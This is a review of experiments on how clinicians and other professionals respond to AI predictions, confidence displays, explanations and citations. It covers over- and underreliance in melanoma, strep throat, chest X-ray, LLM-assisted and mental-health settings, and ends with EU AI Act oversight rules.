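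Professionals may respond differently from the lay participants in most experiments. A crowdworker who guesses incomes from census data has little information that the model lacks and loses two cents for a mistake, whereas a doctor can examine the patient or order a test and is responsible for the outcome. The extra information should make it more worthwhile to question an uncertain prediction, but experience can also lead doctors to dismiss good advice.

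### Equal trust in confident and uncertain predictions

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an AI that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Between July and December 2022, 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both that diagnosis and an explanation that named features such as "grey patterns" and outlined them on the image.

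The explanation used the words "strong evidence" for a feature if the AI's calibrated probability was above 70% and "some evidence" if it was lower. A prediction counted as confident if at least one feature had strong evidence.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis, explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in confident predictions (1–10) | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Trust in uncertain predictions (1–10) | 6.67 | 6.96 |
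| Own confidence, AI confident (1–10) | 7.54 | 7.82 |
| Own confidence, AI uncertain (1–10) | 7.47 | 7.69 |
| Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

When clinicians could see the AI's confidence, they trusted its confident and uncertain predictions about equally (6.95 and 6.96, p = .6). They were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was confident, by 0.13 points. But the gap was already 0.07 points when they couldn't see the AI's confidence, so showing it can't have added much.

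Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis. It averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed.

The explanations raised trust overall but did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .34). Chanda and colleagues report an average increase in trust of 17.5%, although the averages in the table rise by only about 3.5%. The 17.5% figure probably averages the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases from a low starting point. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 is 100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 is only 50%.

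The wording may have been too subtle to have an effect. "Some evidence" doesn't sound like a warning, and it describes a feature of the image rather than the diagnosis. The AI diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two suspicious features, but one strong feature was enough for the prediction to count as confident. If it gave one feature a probability of 90% and another 55%, and the two were independent, the probability that both were present would be about 50%, but a clinician would still have read "strong evidence". A sentence about the probability of melanoma itself would have been a better test.

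The comparison also covers trust and the clinicians' own confidence, so it can't show whether they followed uncertain advice less often.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found a stronger response than the melanoma study did in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 healthcare professionals. The result is no more reassuring, because high confidence scores raised trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the AI, and people took longer to decide. A score is easier to notice than the difference between "strong" and "some" evidence, which may explain why the two studies differ. However, the sample was small.

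### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

The 223 dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues mostly ignored the AI, although its advice was good and its stated confidence was about right. They had 15.5 years of experience on average and took part online in the summer of 2023. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions, or 79%. Its ratings were always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, equivalent to 75% to 85% confidence.

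When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatologists switched to the advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 86%. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas accepting every recommendation would have raised it to 79%.

Underreliance on the AI caused far more errors here than overreliance, the usual subject of warnings about medical AI. The dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,245 times and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice only 82 times.

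The scoring makes participants look somewhat more stubborn than they were. For a malignant lesion, only a rating above 60 counted as right. Someone who started at 30, saw the AI's 83 and moved to 55 would have gone almost halfway towards the advice, yet the scoring would count them as having rejected it. But most people didn't move that far, and on average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

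All the advice had roughly the same confidence, so the experiment can't show how dermatologists respond to an uncertain prediction. It does show that an accurate figure of about 80% may not persuade an expert to reconsider. The dermatologists knew the AI's overall accuracy, but they received no feedback on their own answers during the task. Some may have assumed they were right more than 80% of the time, when the dermatologists' average was about 63%.

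Dermatologists with more than five years' experience relied on the AI slightly less than their less experienced colleagues, but their accuracy improved by about as much. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct advice (measured by RAIR) and less likely to resist its wrong advice (measured by RSR). However, trust explained little of the variation in either measure. Küper and colleagues report that it explained 24% for RAIR and 21% for RSR, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The published figures appear to be correlations that should have been squared.

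### Less trust, more agreement

Professionals can also follow a system's advice more often while trusting it less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to judge whether patients had strep throat. Each provider judged four cases with the Centor score, an established checklist of symptoms, and then four with a mock-up of an AI that analysed photos of the throat. Providers agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score and were more accurate when using it, but they trusted it less and more often asked for an in-person test.

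Asking for a test is a sensible way to handle doubt, and many experiments with lay participants don't offer that option. The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret. The researchers made the AI right in every case, so nobody could rely on it too much. The Centor score gave a likelihood of only 11% to 17% for patients who did have strep throat, whereas the AI displayed just "positive" or "negative". A provider who read "17%" and predicted no strep throat was reasoning correctly, but the analysis counted the answer as wrong. Part of the AI's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing a label that was always right with a stated probability.

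### When a citation seems to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studies citations, which can make an answer look well founded without stating any confidence. The researchers built CORA, which searches medical guidelines and textbooks and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The experiment used a version of CORA with Llama-4 Scout, an open model.

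In the study, published in August 2026, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered on their own, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

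Physicians' ratings of the citations helped predict whether CORA's answer was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 65.8% when a majority did not.

What happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right depended heavily on those ratings:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
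|---|---|---|
| Number of disagreements | 144 | 75 |
| CORA right | 121 (84%) | 50 (67%) |
| Right advice adopted (RAIR) | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Wrong advice resisted (RSR) | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| Physician finally right | 101 (70%) | 40 (53%) |

Physicians adopted correct advice more than twice as often when a citation seemed to support it. But when CORA was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the advice, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

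The 92% in the right-hand column overstates the physicians' judgement, because it came with a great deal of underreliance. They avoided 23 errors by rejecting unsupported advice, but missed 33 chances to correct their own mistakes. If they had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 67% of these disagreements instead of 53%.

The citations may not have caused the fall in resistance. The researchers did not assign supportive citations to particular answers but relied on the physicians' own ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already suspected that CORA was right might have read the passage more generously and also been more willing to switch. The resistance figures come from just 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also had to rate every passage, which probably made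 them read more carefully than they would on an ordinary working day.

### Why a misleading cue can raise average accuracy

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the appearance of support did cause these differences. It would then raise the adoption of right advice by 43 percentage points and lower resistance to wrong advice by 57. If the AI is right in a share $q$ of the disagreements, the change in the share of right final answers is

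$$0.43q - 0.57(1-q)$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above about 57%. CORA was right in 78% of these disagreements, so adding a supportive-looking citation to every answer would raise accuracy in them by about 21 points, even if the citations were meaningless. Exaggerated confidence scores improved people's answers in the 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues for the same reason.

A hospital therefore can't tell from average accuracy whether a citation, heatmap or confidence score is misleading. The average can rise even as the remaining errors become harder to catch, and those errors harm the patients who receive the wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the doctor and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong.

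They also argue that the pattern probably extends to confidence scores and heatmaps. This is plausible, but their experiment tested only citations. Establishing it would require varying the correctness of the advice and the quality of the evidence separately. They propose doing this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely concern the same topic.

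The last kind is probably the most dangerous in practice. A passage about the right drug can look convincing even if it doesn't contain the dose the doctor needs. A useful display would show the doctor whether a passage establishes the answer or is only about the same subject, and would warn them when the search found little.

### Text, heatmaps and chest X-rays

The form of an explanation can also affect how convincing it looks. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 images. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap of the regions that influenced the AI, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

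Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

Participants liked the text best, although it led to more overreliance than the heatmap. On average, they estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though both used the same classifier.

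Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was relatively accurate, people were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. A poor explanation of a wrong diagnosis could help them notice the error, at least with heatmaps. Checking that every sentence in an explanation is true is therefore not enough to protect the reader, since "Oxygen is low and the patient has a cough" may be accurate even when the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

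Text and heatmaps worked best together when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. People were then 7.1 points more accurate with both than with text alone. The heatmap may have let them check whether the text described something visible in the right place. It can't confirm that the text is right, because it shows only where the model found influential patterns.

Kayser and colleagues did not vary how much the AI hedged, so their experiment did not test the effect of hedging. The AI had learned to write explanations from real radiology reports, so it mixed firm and tentative phrases as radiologists usually do. The researchers treated this mixture as a natural part of written explanations. They cite one study, by Calisto and colleagues (2023), that did examine how assertively an AI should make suggestions to clinicians in medical imaging.

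### What screening psychologists want to know

For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to predict whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The software ran the model 100 times with random parts switched off and drew the resulting probabilities as a violin plot, a shape thickest where most of the results fall. The shape's position showed each treatment's probability, and its spread showed how much the runs differed.

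The psychologists used both the probability and the uncertainty around it. One thought a 70% probability might be enough if there was little uncertainty around it, but would send a case to the whole team if the shapes for two treatments overlapped too much. A single figure such as 57% would not show the spread, which reflects model uncertainty.

The researchers defined "confidence" as the probability and "uncertainty" as the width of the distribution. The psychologists often mixed up these terms, but they explained the plots correctly in their own words, with phrases such as "a lot more unsure". A plain label like "the model's estimates range from 20% to 40%" might therefore work better than a technical term with a definition.

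The psychologists also valued the lists of factors for and against each prediction. One fictional patient had low scores on all the main questionnaires but had answered "yes" when asked about having a phobia. Several psychologists missed this answer until they saw it in the explanation.

Other requests concerned the limits of the model:

- **What it leaves out.** All five considered the lack of patients' free-text answers a serious limitation, because that text can change the meaning of a score. They also wanted to know whether the prediction took suicide risk into account.
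- **When not to trust it.** Kelly and colleagues report that the psychologists wanted alerts based on the model's own uncertainty before the clinic put it to use.
- **Its track record.** They had seen no evidence of how often the model was right and made future use conditional on it.

The psychologists would let the model speed up clear cases by sending patients straight to an interview, but they did not want it to turn anyone away. An unnecessary interview wastes an hour and may distress the patient, while a wrong rejection denies someone treatment, so a confidence threshold that is high enough for acceptance could be far too low for rejection.

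Five people from one clinic can't represent clinicians in general, and these five were already fairly positive about AI. The interviews also record what they said they would do with fictional patients. The melanoma study is a reason for caution, because clinicians who say they want to know a model's uncertainty may still not act on it.

### Judges, loan officers and analysts

There is much less evidence outside medicine. Judges, loan officers, social workers and intelligence analysts all use or might use predictions in their decisions, but few experiments seem to test how they respond to the wording of an AI's uncertainty. Studies often use material from these professions but recruit participants from outside them. Wintle and colleagues, for example, had members of the public read statements from US intelligence reports.

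Results from dermatologists are a risky substitute for studies of other professions. A doctor can often order another test and later learn whether the diagnosis was right, but a loan officer who rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, and so learns little from experience about when to override the model. Professionals who must justify their decisions in writing may also find it safer to follow a number than to explain why they ignored it. Researchers could test whether a hedge would make that explanation easier by giving members of one profession the same cases with different wording and recording separately how they use right and wrong advice.

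### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, lending and recruitment. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Neither article requires a confidence figure for each prediction or prescribes any wording. The requirements do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that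 took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The second group would probably include the pneumonia classifier, as a medical device.
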